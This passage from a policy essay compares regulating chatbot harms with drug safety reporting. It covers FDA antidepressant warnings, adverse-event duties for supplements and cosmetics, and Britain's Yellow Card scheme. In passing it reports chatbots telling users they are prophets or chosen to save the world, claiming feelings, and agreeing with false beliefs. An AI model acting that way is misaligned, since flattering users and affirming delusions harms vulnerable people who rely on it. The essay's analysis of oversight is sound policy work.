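Drug regulators have faced this problem with antidepressants, whose users are already at risk of suicide. Individual reports of suicidal patients could not show whether the drugs had contributed. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 trials with more than 4,400 children and teenagers. It found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4 percent of those on antidepressants and 2 percent of those on placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. Because patients had been assigned to the drug or placebo at random, the added risk could be separated from the risk of the illness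 itself, and the FDA ordered its strongest type of warning.

Christine Lu and colleagues reported in the BMJ in 2014 that after the warnings about antidepressants, young Americans used fewer of the drugs and more of them poisoned themselves with drugs, which the researchers took as a sign of suicide attempts. Other researchers dispute that the warnings were the cause. But a warning about chatbots could drive away people who were getting some help from them, so a regulator would also need to measure what happens to users after the warning.

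### No approved purpose or dose

The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition at a particular dose, so it can weigh the drug's harms against the benefit to those patients. A chatbot has no such specific purpose, and the same program that helps people with tax forms can also tell a user that he is a prophet. JCOTS argues that it makes little sense for policy to separate companion apps from general chatbots used for company, because they use the same technology and carry the same risks.

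Without an approved purpose, it is difficult to say when a chatbot's harms outweigh its benefits. But a duty to report harm doesn't depend on prior approval. In the United States, dietary supplements don't need FDA approval before sale, but a 2006 law requires their makers to report serious adverse events within 15 business days. Congress imposed a similar duty on cosmetics companies in 2022. These rules are better models for chatbots than the rules for prescription drugs, at least for reporting individual cases.

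Dose is harder to measure. Hours of use are easy to count, and SB 243 already requires a reminder to take a break every three hours when a company knows that the user is a minor. But hours alone don't distinguish a user who is getting help with algebra from one who is being told they have been chosen to save the world. A company would do better to record both the hours and what the chatbot was doing, such as claiming to have feelings or agreeing with a false belief. Researchers don't yet know how much exposure is dangerous, and company reports that included both measures could help them find out.

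### No FDA for chatbots

No American agency can order a chatbot company to run a safety trial, rewrite its warnings or withdraw a model, as the FDA can with a drug. Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee an AI law, according to JCOTS, and state attorneys general are often short of staff. The European Commission comes closest, since it can demand information from makers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine the companies. But it does not approve models before release, and its powers over the most capable ones are aimed at large-scale risks, so it is unclear how readily it would use them to address emotional reliance.

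Reporting is worth starting even under a weak regulator, though we shouldn't expect too much from it. Britain started the Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects in thousands of babies. Parliament did not pass a law requiring drug licences until 1968, and in the meantime a committee without legal powers collected the reports. The committee could still influence manufacturers, because their trade association had promised that members would not sell a new drug against its advice. AI companies have made no comparable promise about new models. A state health department that received a report of the doubling could ask the company to go back to the old version, but the company could refuse.
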